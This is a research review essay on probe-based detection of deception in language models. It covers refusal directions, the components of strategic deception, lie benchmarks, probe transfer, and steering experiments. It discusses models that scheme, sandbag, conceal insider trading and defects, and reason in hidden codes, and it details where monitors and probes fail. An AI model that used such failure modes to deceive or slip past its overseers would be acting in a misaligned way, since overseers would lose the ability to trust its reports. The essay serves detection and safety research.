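We naturally describe refusal in intentional terms, as a decision, but Arditi and colleagues could largely switch it off by removing one direction. A commenter raised this case against Angelou and Smith, who accepted that some intentional states have simple correspondences. They object to assuming that every state of interest will have one.

Later work has made refusal look less simple. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions in every model tested. A cone here is a set of directions that each strengthen refusal, as does any mixture of them with positive weights. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares refusal directions computed separately for 11 kinds of refusal. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, and several were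 nearly perpendicular. Yet steering with the different directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Ablating one component left others in place.

Refusal has several overlapping representations, but researchers can still control it with simple tools, which makes it more plausible that deception has a usable direction too. The strength of this evidence depends on how similar the two behaviours are, and there are reasons to doubt that they are very similar. Developers deliberately train chat models to refuse, and Smith and colleagues note that models vary widely in whether they weigh up a request or merely react to a superficial cue. A single direction could plausibly represent a reaction to a cue. Refusing also doesn't require a model to work out what the user believes.

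Smith's point about AlphaZero also applies to refusal, since a refusal direction may represent the decision to refuse but not the reasons for it. A similar direction for deception might represent a decision to say something false. A model makes that decision both when it tries to fool its developers and when it writes dialogue for a villain, and only the reasons distinguish the two cases.

### Whether a reliable correlate is enough

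A detector can work by responding to something that reliably accompanies deception, without explaining deception itself. Smith and colleagues give the example of interrogation, which works to some extent because people are more likely to be stressed when they lie, although they can lie without stress. A probe might likewise detect some side effect of deception in a model's activations. In the discussion under their post, one of the two authors conceded that a supervised probe might not require solving the problem they describe. He also accepted that they had possibly been overconfident in predicting that many more interpretability results would still not yield a reliable detector.

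This reply refutes the claim that we must understand how intentions arise from algorithms before we can detect any deception. But a correlate is useful only in cases where it holds, and the lookup table shows that a correlate need not exist. Researchers would still have to test any particular correlate on strategic deception to find out how widely it holds. They would also have to define what the probe is supposed to detect, and even a definition of lying refers to what the model believes.

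One commenter on the post proposed a correlate of deception that could cover every case. If models represent their beliefs in a simple way, a detector could compare what a model believes with what it says, which would catch all intentional lies and therefore all strategic deception. The authors replied that a model might have a simple representation of the fact that Paris is in France but not of whether a safeguard is adequate or a program is secure. They added that someone can deceive by saying whatever the listener wants to hear, without knowing or caring whether it is true.

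A signal that tracked lying perfectly would still miss deception through true but misleading statements. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive without saying anything false.

Removing deception is harder than detecting it, because removal requires a direction that helps cause the behaviour. Calming a nervous liar would not make him honest. Likewise, deleting a side effect of deception would leave the deception intact and disable the detector that relied on that side effect. For red, detection and removal could use the same direction because Fraser and Wielopolski had made the network route the colour through it.

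Whether a partial correlate is good enough also depends on what we use it for. Smith distinguishes looking for examples of worrying behaviour from trying to guarantee that there is none. A probe that responds to only some kinds of deception could still lead investigators to a deceptive model, and they could then look for other evidence. But a low score from the same probe would be weak evidence that a model was honest, because the model might be deceiving in a way the probe does not detect.

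## The case for starting with the components of deception

Angelou and Smith suggest that if deception is too complex to have a direction of its own, researchers could start with the simpler abilities it depends on. A detector for an ability that every deceiver needs could become part of the final deception detector, whereas a detector for red can only be practice. Researchers also wouldn't have to wait for models to scheme before collecting examples, because these abilities probably already exist to some degree in ordinary models.

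### Five components and their labels

Angelou and Smith think strategic deception probably requires:

- a model of the world, which the system uses to predict what its actions will lead to (the predictions can be wrong)
- a model of itself, including what it knows and whether it is in training, in a test or in real use
- a model of the user, including what the user believes and wants
- goals that it pursues over a long period
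- reasoning that its overseers can't read

Other researchers divide deception differently. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists three requirements: awareness of the situation, goal-directed behaviour and theory of mind (the ability to represent what others believe). *AI Deception* (2025) has a longer list that includes planning and persuasion. Neither list includes hidden reasoning, and Angelou and Smith call it a requirement only when someone monitors the model's written reasoning. Goals and theory of mind are on all three lists, but are among the hardest components to label.

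The state of the world is easy to label when researchers build the world themselves. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a small text-based maze in which it had to collect a key to open a door. They knew the true state of the maze at every step, so they could check what their probes read from the model's activations. Before the model began to reason about its next move, the probes always correctly identified whether it held the key, even in states left out of their training. They placed the model within one step of its true position 95.5% of the time.

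Researchers can also label one part of a model's knowledge of its situation, whether it is being tested, because they know which prompts come from tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that a probe could separate tests from real use with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model it covered. But such probes may be responding to the format of the prompt. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), a probe classified 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests after the experimenters rewrote them in formats such as multiple choice. Training on prompts whose format varied independently of their purpose cut this to 7.2%. Awareness that a model doesn't put into words is harder to detect. The best of ten probes in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks.

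Labels for the user model have a similar problem. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a model's activations, with accuracies of 94% to 98%. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier with no access to the model scores 91% to 98% from the wording of the user's messages alone, so the probes' accuracy can't show that the model represents its user. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) provides better evidence from an intervention. Changing a model's internal estimate of the user's intent changed whether it refused the same request. But a deceiver also needs to track what the user believes, which is different from who the user is or what they intend.

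Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. They used mazes, where the goal label looks obvious because the prompt specifies which square to reach. But when they added a key to a maze with no door, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Smith and colleagues point out that we can usually assume an animal has a drive such as hunger or fear, and infer its beliefs from its behaviour. We have no comparable set of drives to assume for language models.

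Researchers can easily label hidden reasoning only if they know the code. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) compares a model's activations on encoded reasoning with its activations on plain words. The activations were most similar where the encoded text discussed the same concept as the plain words, particularly in the middle layers. This is encouraging, but if a model had invented its own code, researchers would not have the key to check the results.

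The component with the best labels is whether the model knows the answer to a question, which is a small part of its self-model. Researchers can label it by asking the question and checking the answer. This component also bears directly on lying, because a model that says it doesn't know the answer is lying only if it does know.

### Lies and honest answers in the same words

In November 2026, Md. Abdullah Al Zami and colleagues at BRAC University tested whether this component could help detect lies. Their study, *The Geometry of Lies*, centres on one dataset from Liars' Bench. The dataset presents a model with a question on a hazardous subject, and the model has only to say whether it knows the answer. A denial is a lie if the model can answer the question when it has no reason to hide its knowledge, and honest otherwise.

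For Llama-3.3-70B, the main model in the study, the dataset has 139 lies, of which 125 are denials of knowledge. Only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers are denials. A rule that checks whether the reply denies knowledge, without using the model's internals, therefore scores an AUROC of 0.916. To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues also scored their detectors on the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these 190 replies, 78 are lies.

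Some labels in the knowledge-denial dataset may be wrong. Its questions come from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, and *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) estimates that roughly a third of WMDP may be mislabelled. The paper did not audit the knowledge-denial dataset. But if that dataset's labels depend on the same answer keys, a wrong key could make a model look ignorant when it knew the answer, and its lie would be labelled honest.

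### Persona directions and the wording of a denial

Al Zami and colleagues began by extending a method from *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026). Mahadik and Skapars had a language model play eight deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower, and answer the same ten questions about disclosing awkward facts in each role. They then took the difference of means between the deceptive and honest roles. They reasoned that a language model infers what sort of character is speaking and that this inference shapes everything it writes, so a direction for deceptive characters might detect many kinds of lie.

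They also found the three directions along which the roles differed most and trained probes only on an answer's position along those directions (its persona coordinates). For most pairs of datasets, these probes transferred from one to the other better than probes trained on the full activations, but they sometimes did worse on new examples from the dataset they were trained on. The models were small, with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

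When Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the persona direction for Llama-3.3-70B, it failed on denials of knowledge. It inverted the ranking at the layer Liars' Bench uses (0.148) and scored 0.593 at the middle layer. All eight deceptive roles mislead by controlling what they disclose, and none pretends to be ignorant. The team therefore added four roles that know the answer and deny it, three that honestly don't know, and three that know and say so. With these roles, the direction scored 0.912 at the middle layer.

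Most of this improvement came from the wording of the replies. The team took a direction built from the new roles alone and set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary answers. At that threshold, it flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest claims to know the answer, so it was in effect detecting "I don't know". On the 190 identically worded replies, the three main persona directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721, no better than some directions chosen at random.

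Random directions can score well above 0.5 here because the lies and the honest denials follow different questions, so their activations differ in many ways unrelated to lying. Al Zami and colleagues drew 1,000 random directions and counted a result as a success only if it clearly beat 97.5% of them. On Llama, that meant beating 0.733.

Even for lies other than knowledge denials, it is unclear how much persona directions have to do with deception. On those lies, the direction that transferred best on Llama came from sycophantic roles and their opposites, with no deceptive role. It scored 0.936, compared with 0.917 for the widened persona direction.

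### A direction for knowing the answer

The second approach needed no role-play and no examples of a model lying. Claude Opus, a model from Anthropic, wrote 60 general questions that a large language model certainly knows how to answer and 60 that nobody can answer, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The researchers put each question into the benchmark's template and then wrote the model's reply themselves. The reply was always a denial, once as "I do not know the answer." and once in slightly different words. With 120 questions and two replies to each, they had 240 sets of activations, each averaged over the tokens of the reply. The knowledge direction v is the difference between the two means, scaled to length 1:

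v = (h̄_known − h̄_unknowable) / ‖h̄_known − h̄_unknowable‖

Here h̄_known is the mean over the denials that follow known questions, and h̄_unknowable is the mean over the other denials. A high score along this direction suggests that the model can answer the question despite its denial.

Because the replies are identical, their wording doesn't affect the difference between the two means. Suppose, as a simplification, that the activations are the sum of a part w, which depends on the words of the reply, and a part k, which depends on whether the model knows the answer. Both means contain the same w, so the difference is (w + k₁) − (w + k₀) = k₁ − k₀. If the model had replied freely, it would mostly have said that it knew the answers to the known questions and didn't know the others, and the difference would have included the contrast between those two replies. A false denial of knowledge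 is worded like an honest admission of ignorance, so the resulting direction might well have ranked lies as honest.

The table gives the AUROC at each model's middle layer on lies and honest denials with the same wording (for Gemma, the same opening sentence). The ordinary probe was trained on statements that a model produced when instructed to be honest or dishonest. The last column gives the 97.5th percentile of scores for random directions.

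| Model | Lies / honest denials | Knowledge direction | Widened persona direction | Ordinary probe | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78 / 112 | 0.793 | 0.721 | 0.779 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 494 / 729 | 0.840 | 0.760 | 0.766 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 435 / 128 | 0.602 | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34 / 85 | 0.585 | 0.624 | 0.481 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on Llama and Mistral, and narrowly on Qwen. It failed on Gemma, though 34 lies are too few to be conclusive. On Llama, the ordinary probe did about as well, so the knowledge direction's main advantage there is that it needed no examples of dishonesty. Mistral is also an exception to the finding about persona directions, since Mahadik and Skapars's original version scored 0.784 there, above the random range.

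The trained detector transferred, since the researchers built the direction from general questions and used it unchanged on lies about hazardous ones. But it may not be detecting knowledge, because the lies and the honest denials within each test follow different questions. The honest denials also concern questions that have answers the model doesn't know, whereas nobody can answer the unknowable questions used to build the direction. A text classifier could tell the known questions from the unknowable ones 95% of the time. When the researchers rebuilt the direction from matched pairs of questions, which were harder to tell apart (86%), they got almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.99.

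A direction can also still respond to wording even if the wording was kept constant while building it. On the whole knowledge-denial dataset, the knowledge direction's score on Llama fell from 0.865 to 0.349 when the researchers removed the part of it that distinguished denials from assertions. On the identically worded replies, removing that part made almost no difference (0.792). Only the tests with controlled wording are therefore good evidence that the direction tracks knowledge.

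Another test used versions of Llama and Mistral that other researchers had trained to know the user's gender and deny knowing it. The knowledge direction scored slightly above the random range on Llama (0.861 against 0.824) but not on Mistral (0.440 against 0.765).

### Strict thresholds

A monitor that reads every conversation has to flag few honest answers, or the people who check its alarms will have too many to review. Al Zami and colleagues therefore measured how many lies each detector caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers. Across the benchmark's datasets, the knowledge direction caught 21% of lies on Llama and Mistral, 7% on Gemma and 2% on Qwen. This test is hard for the knowledge direction because many of the lies don't involve denying knowledge. But the best result for any of the six detectors on any model was still only 47%, from the widened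 persona direction on Llama.

A probe can rank answers well and still catch no lies. The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.936 on Llama's knowledge denials, yet it flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. The lies scored higher than most honest answers in the same dataset, but none reached the threshold, which was set on other text.

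### From the parts to the whole

Detecting that a model knows an answer does not show that it is lying, so a lie detector needs at least one more part, such as a detector for denials. As with belief and assertion, no single weighting of the two detectors' scores catches every lie. Adding the scores ranks a false denial of knowledge highest, but ranks a false claim to know below both honest replies. The right way to combine the scores depends on the kind of lie, which someone monitoring the model would not know in advance.

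Al Zami and colleagues tried a similar sum, adding the knowledge direction to the widened persona direction. On Llama's identically worded replies, the sum scored 0.787, against 0.721 for the persona direction alone. On the full set of knowledge denials, it did no better (0.909 against 0.912), but that set leaves little room for improvement because few of its honest answers are denials.

A model may have all the components of deception without combining them. In three failures that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model chose a direction blocked by a wall, even though it correctly reported the wall when asked. Similarly, a model could represent a user's mistake and have a goal that the mistake would serve, without connecting the two.

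A system can have all five components without deceiving anyone. An AI tutor might notice a pupil's mistake, work out the solution silently and ask a question that helps the pupil find it. The tutor would need a model of the subject, of its own role and of what the pupil wrongly believes, as well as a long-term goal and reasoning the pupil can't see. A deceiver differs in choosing its words because they will cause a false belief. Separate detectors for the five components could all be accurate and still miss that connection between the choice of words and the false belief.

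Components might be more useful for ruling deception out. If a model had no representation of what its overseers believed, it could hardly be deceiving them strategically. But ruling deception out this way would require a detector that almost never missed the component, and the component would have to be necessary for deception. Knowing the truth is not necessary, because a model can deceive people by telling them whatever they want to hear.

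The approach helps less with removing deception, because the components are abilities that an honest assistant also needs. In a small steering test, Al Zami and colleagues subtracted the knowledge direction from Llama's activations while asking whether it knew the answers to hazardous questions, with no pressure to lie. Denials rose from 5% to 70%, but the model still gave the answers when asked for them directly, so its reports about itself had become less accurate. Random directions of the same size raised denials by at most 10 percentage points.

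Angelou and Smith accept that some components may be as complex as deception itself, or that a model may represent them only tacitly. In that case, they suggest training a classifier on many examples of the component without trying to understand how the model computes it. This is feasible for a component such as knowing an answer, because labels are easy to get. For long-term goals, researchers would first have to find out which goals a model has.

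## Whether truth and lying share a linear structure

A detector trained on simple facts can work on lies only if something in the model's activations distinguishes both true statements from false ones and honest answers from lies. There is good evidence that a single direction separates true from false statements across many kinds of simple facts. It is less clear whether that direction also separates honest answers from lies, partly because researchers disagree about what to conclude when a detector fails to transfer.

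### Truth directions across tasks

The most encouraging results come from short statements that are plainly true or false. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons between numbers and tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean. *How High Is 0.6?* checks whether wording alone could explain the result. A classifier given only the words labeled 49% of the translation statements correctly, compared with 97% for the probes. The probes must have detected something that tracks truth, or at least plausibility.

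Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They had a model answer questions from seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and trained a probe on each dataset to separate right answers from wrong ones. Probes for three general-knowledge datasets worked on one another's questions, but most other pairs transferred poorly. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. When they forced each probe to use only a few dimensions, probes for different tasks mostly used different dimensions.

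*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared directions for correct answers on three tests in five models and found even lower cosines between them. No cosine exceeded 0.31, and most were within 0.17 of zero.

These values are low, but higher than would be expected for random directions. Two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of Azizian and colleagues' main model would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. But real activations vary mostly along a few dimensions, so directions fitted to them can overlap for reasons unrelated to truth.

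Azizian and colleagues labelled answers as right or wrong, and the wrong ones were presumably mistakes rather than lies. Their probes were probably detecting something like uncertainty, which could easily look different in arithmetic than in trivia. The probes' poor transfer between kinds of mistake is therefore only indirect evidence about lies.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tested truth and lying together, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B. They used five kinds of truth:

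- definitional, such as the number of sides of a triangle
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as what follows from two premises
- fictional, such as who carried the ring to Mordor
- ethical, where the model judges whether an action is wrong

For each of the first four, a language model wrote about 600 true statements and 600 false ones, and the researchers removed poor examples by hand. They varied how the false statements were made, for instance by changing a number instead of adding "not", so a probe couldn't rely on one word. They adapted the ethical examples from an existing dataset.

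The first of their two lying datasets contains the sycophantic lies described earlier, in which the model replaces its own answer with the user's. Each lie is paired with an honest answer to the same question, asked by the same fictional user, who now favours the model's original answer. Llama switched to the user's answer in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it was confident.

In Ying and colleagues' second dataset, called expectation-inverted, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true or false statement follows. They count the true statements as lies because the user expects false ones. This stretches the word "lie", since nobody has asserted anything they believe to be false. But the dataset separates being untrue from contradicting the user's expectations, whereas a false reply to an ordinary factual question does both. On this dataset, a probe that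 tracked literal truth would score near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations would score near 1.

They also used existing honesty benchmarks, in which a model writes its own answers and has some reason to deceive. For example, it might conceal insider trading or deliberately do badly on a test (sandbagging).

Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four and on some of the honesty benchmarks. But they scored only about 0.55 on both sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, so they did not consistently track either literal truth or the user's expectations there. Transfer also failed in the other direction. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the kinds of truth, which means it tended to rank true and false statements in the wrong order.

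However, a probe trained on all the datasets at once did about as well on each of them as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that truth directions range from those that work on every dataset to those that work on only one. A probe trained on a single dataset may find a mixture of them.

### What failed transfer leaves open

A probe can fail to transfer even when a shared direction exists, because training favours whatever best separates the training examples. Suppose activations have two dimensions. The first tracks truth everywhere, and the second tracks something that accompanies truth in one dataset and falsehood in another:

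| | True statements | False statements | Difference of means, halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | (1, 3) | (−1, −3) | (1, 3) |
| Second dataset | (1, −3) | (−1, 3) | (1, −3) |
| Both together | (1, 0) on average | (−1, 0) on average | (1, 0) |

A probe trained on the first dataset gives the second dataset's true statements a score of −8 and its false ones a score of 8, so it gets every case wrong. But the direction (1, 0) separates true from false statements in both datasets, and training on them together finds it.

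In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played lies told by Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.706 on false reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then split the activations into principal components, the directions along which the role-play data varied most, and retrained the probe on about 15 of them, which raised the scores to about 0.93 and 0.83. They chose the components using labelled examples of the new kind of lie, but still fit the probe's weights only on role-play data. The role-play data therefore contained a direction that transferred well but that ordinary training had missed.

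Finding that direction without labels from the new setting is harder. Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to judge from examples which components looked general. The method recovered 78% of the possible improvement for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging.

Failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that no shared direction exists, and success after joint training is weak evidence that truth and lying have much in common. Suppose truth in trivia lies along (1, 0), truth in arithmetic lies along (0, 1), and neither dataset varies along the other's direction. The sum, (1, 1), ranks both datasets correctly even though the two directions are unrelated. Azizian and colleagues saw this pattern in their data. The sum of their seven separate probes performed about as well as one probe trained on all seven datasets, and both came close to the individual probes. When they left the target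 task out of training, performance dropped substantially, and no weighted sum of the other six directions recovered the loss.

For sycophantic lies in the chat model, the evidence for a general direction comes mainly from joint training. Ying and colleagues raise the possibility that this direction is a sum of unrelated ones. This is less of a worry for the five kinds of truth, because a probe trained on any one of them works on the rest. A sum would detect only the kinds of lie in its training set, whereas a feature common to all lies might also detect new ones. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception could evade even a broadly trained detector.

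They also erased information to look for directions shared across datasets and directions specific to one. They trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction, and repeated the process to find further general directions. The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. After removing the general directions, they could still train a probe for each dataset that worked on that dataset but was close to chance on the others.

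In another test, erasing everything that a linear probe could use to detect one kind of truth left probes for the other kinds working perfectly on their own data. However, those probes no longer transferred to some of the datasets they had worked on before. In a simple model of these results, most of the shared structure lay in directions common to three to six datasets. A researcher who ablates truth in one domain therefore cannot assume that it is gone in the others.

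### Comparing directions using the target data

The plain cosine gives every dimension equal weight, although some barely vary and so have little effect on a probe's scores. In Ying and colleagues' data, most of the variation fell within fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions. They therefore compared probes using the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights dimensions by how much the target data vary:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

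Here a and b are the two probe directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the target activations, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together.

The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) from the earlier example have a plain cosine of (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposite. But if the first dimension has a variance of 100 in new target data, the second has a variance of 1, and the two vary independently, the Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9), or about 0.83. The probes differ only in the sign they give the second dimension, which varies far less than the first, so they rank most examples similarly. For the second dataset in the table, where the transferred probe got everything wrong, the same formula gives −1.

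The Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. The definitional probe scored 0.99 on empirical statements even though its plain cosine with the empirical probe was close to zero. Low plain cosines like those Azizian and colleagues report are therefore poor evidence that two tasks share nothing, though the failed transfers they report still need an explanation.

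The close fit is partly expected, because the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. If one probe works on that data, another that gives similar scores will usually work too.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) explains why the relationship between AUROC and Mahalanobis cosine is nearly a straight line. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for the two classes, divided by the typical spread within a class. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the target probe separates the classes very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²). At s = 1, the AUROC is 0.76 and the cosine is about 0.45. At s = 2, they are 0.92 and about 0.71. Both curves level off as s grows, so plotting one against the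 other gives almost a straight line.

The fit held in three models and on 24 datasets, some unrelated to truth, with R² always above 0.93. It was worse for difference-of-means probes (R² of 0.79), which are common in this field. In simulations, it also weakened when one class was much rarer than the other, as deception presumably would be in real use.

A more basic limitation is that calculating the Mahalanobis cosine requires activations from the target setting and a probe already trained there. For strategic deception, training that probe requires labelled examples, which are hard to get. Researchers can therefore use the cosine to explain why a detector did or didn't transfer, but not to choose in advance which easy concept to start with.

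### The effect of post-training

Sycophantic lies were closer to other falsehoods before developers trained the models to be assistants. Ying and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the chat models made from them. They trained probes on the kinds of truth other than ethical and tested them on sycophantic lies. In the Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters, the probes scored 0.74 in the base versions but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. (These probes used different training settings from the ones that scored 0.55.)

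The base-model result suggests that sycophantic lies and simple falsehoods have something in common, though 0.74 is too low for a reliable detector. The drop suggests that post-training can weaken a detector's transfer, so developers should retest the detector after any further training. Qwen models showed the same pattern, but only when the researchers constrained the probes' weights more strongly.

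Ying and colleagues suggest that this change in geometry may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison shows that the two changes occur together, but not that one causes the other.

### Similar geometry in different models and languages

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) makes the boldest claim about shared structure, that deception looks similar even in different models. Activations from different models can't be compared directly because they have different numbers of dimensions. Nyoma therefore described each activation by its cosine similarity to the same model's activations on 48 neutral prompts, so that every activation became a list of 48 numbers that could be compared across models.

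Probes trained on one of three small models and tested on another scored 0.933 on average. The average was 0.821 when the lies also came from a different format (a bluffing game instead of role-play, or the reverse). Within one model, a probe trained on English lies scored 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

The prompts that elicited lies were longer than the honest ones, so Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to the same length. This didn't change the result across languages, but the results across models were mixed. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed high, at 0.87 to 0.90, but it collapsed or inverted in pairs that included Phi-3, with one falling from 0.96 to nearly 0. Nyoma suspects that the filler affects Phi-3 unusually, but could not rule out that the original result depended on length.

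Padding also leaves a more serious problem unsolved. The lying prompts contained an instruction to say something false and the honest prompts did not, so a probe that detected such an instruction in any language would have done just as well. The test across formats is more convincing, but the lying prompts in both formats included an instruction to mislead.

Nyoma also proposes residual rank, a measure that doesn't depend on a direction. It is 1 minus the eight largest singular values' share of the total, so it is higher when the activations for a prompt are spread over more dimensions. One small model learned to answer correctly by default and falsely after a trigger, while another learned only the false answers. Residual rank was 0.165 for the first model when it lied and 0.077 for the second.

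Nyoma attributes the difference to a conflict between what the first model knew and what it said. But only the first model's prompts contained the trigger, and residual rank rises with prompt length, so the extra tokens may explain at least part of the difference. In a separate role-play test with padded prompts, residual rank was still higher for the lie on all 20 facts.

### One direction or several

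Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, used Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters to compare four accounts of what deception probes detect. Deception might have a single direction, occupy a subspace of several dimensions, or form a cone, as refusal seems to. Or the probes might only measure entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token.

Kumar's results are strong evidence against entropy as the explanation for the probes' performance. Entropy's correlation with the probes' scores never exceeded 0.454, and removing its contribution lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

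Kumar also rejects the idea of a single direction, because probes limited to one dimension scored only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more did much better. But *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), Paper Notes' summary of the study, explains that these dimensions were principal components. The result therefore shows that deception doesn't lie along the direction in which the activations vary most. A single direction could still detect it, because any linear probe uses one direction, however many dimensions it draws on, and Kumar's full probes scored at least 0.998 on data like their training set.

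The better argument against a single direction is that probes transferred badly between three sources of deception: false answers to factual questions, role-play, and the MASK benchmark. According to Paper Notes, retraining them at the layer that worked best for the target did not help. A poor choice of layer therefore doesn't explain the bad transfer, but the probes could still have missed a shared direction, as Yoo and Skapars's first probe did.

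In Kumar's test of writing style, the probes did much worse when the models wrote in styles such as pirate talk or sarcasm, and the largest model's average fell to 0.485, no better than guessing. After Kumar added four of the eight styles to the training data, the average on the other four was 0.983. The signal was already there in the first test, but the original training set was too narrow for the probes to find it.

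It may not have been a signal of deception, however. Kumar obtained the lies by instructing the models to give false answers. According to Paper Notes, the models sometimes answered correctly anyway, so 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples in the main dataset may not have been real deception. The probes still scored almost perfectly on these labels, which suggests that they were detecting the instruction to lie. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) provides better evidence. It compares instructed lies with lies that Llama-3.1-70B told because the scenario gave it an incentive. The directions for the two kinds of lie had cosines of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, against about 0.01 for random directions. Instructed and uninstructed deception therefore seem to overlap considerably in that model, but not completely.

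### Detecting and steering

A direction shared by truth and lying might still be useless for making a model honest. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B while it answered factual questions. Directions specific to one dataset raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, whereas the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Both effects are small, and the test involved no lying, so it is weak evidence of whether the general direction could stop a model that was trying to deceive. But we would expect this result if the general direction were a sum of specific ones, some of them irrelevant to factual questions.

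Nyoma also failed to steer models with the deception direction. Adding it never produced a coherent lie in eight attempts, and subtracting it never restored the truth. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a similar gap between detection and steering for hallucination. One direction perfectly identified questions about things that don't exist, but steering with it made the models' fabrications worse. Another direction did make the models decline to answer, but it was only a weak detector, and its cosine with the first was between 0.12 and 0.20.

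In Luikham's experiments, the best directions for steering came from the last token of the prompt, while probes worked best on the tokens of the reply. At the last prompt token, a probe could barely detect uninstructed deception (0.604). Steering with a direction from instructed lies cut the average omission rating in uninstructed cases from 49.7 to 17.4 out of 100.

In *Caught and Corrected*, Glover reports that one direction can be used both to detect deception and to reduce it. Glover placed four models in 48 scenarios that gave them a reason to hide an awkward fact, such as a product defect, without telling them to lie. The difference of means between deceptive and honest replies detected deception with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97. Steering with directions built the same way raised the share of honest replies from at most 7% to between 77% and 99%, even though the prompt ordered the models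 to conceal the problem. Steering worked in only three to nine of each model's layers, so Nyoma's failure may be due to the choice of layer. The small model or the use of instructed lies could also explain it.

A language model graded the replies in Glover's study, and it seems to have scored honesty leniently. In one scenario, a battery lost about 40% of its capacity in six months. The steered model told the customer that the battery "degrades completely" and could not be fixed, and the grader scored this as fully honest. The steering may have made the models more likely to admit faults without making them more accurate. Glover found that the steering direction was almost identical to one built from ratings of concealment alone (cosines of 0.98 to 1.00). The steering direction also came from examples of deception, so its success supports repeating the procedure on deception more than reusing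 a direction learned from simple facts.

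## Whether a detector survives a change in the kind of lie

A detector trained on one kind of lie should transfer to another kind more easily than a detector trained on simple facts transfers to strategic deception. Researchers can test the easier case now because they have labelled datasets of several kinds of lie. If detectors often fail even there, researchers would need to test a detector developed on an easy concept directly on strategic deception before assuming it works.

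### Probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research used simple facts to train a probe meant to detect the intention to deceive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe it in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* as an instruction-pair probe. One prompt tells a model to pretend to be an honest person, and another a deceptive one. The researchers insert the same factual statement as the model's reply to both, and train a logistic regression to tell from the activations which prompt preceded it. They leave out the last five tokens of each statement, so the text might stop at "The blue whale is the", before the word "largest" or "smallest". The probe therefore can't succeed by recognising falsehoods.

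Natarajan and colleagues report that this probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on scenarios such as insider trading and sandbagging, although it was trained only on short factual statements. This is some of the most encouraging evidence that simple training data can be enough. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute later found a discrepancy in how the released code set the probe's threshold. In the published results, the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Correcting the threshold lowered the first figure to 73.2% but didn't change the AUROC.

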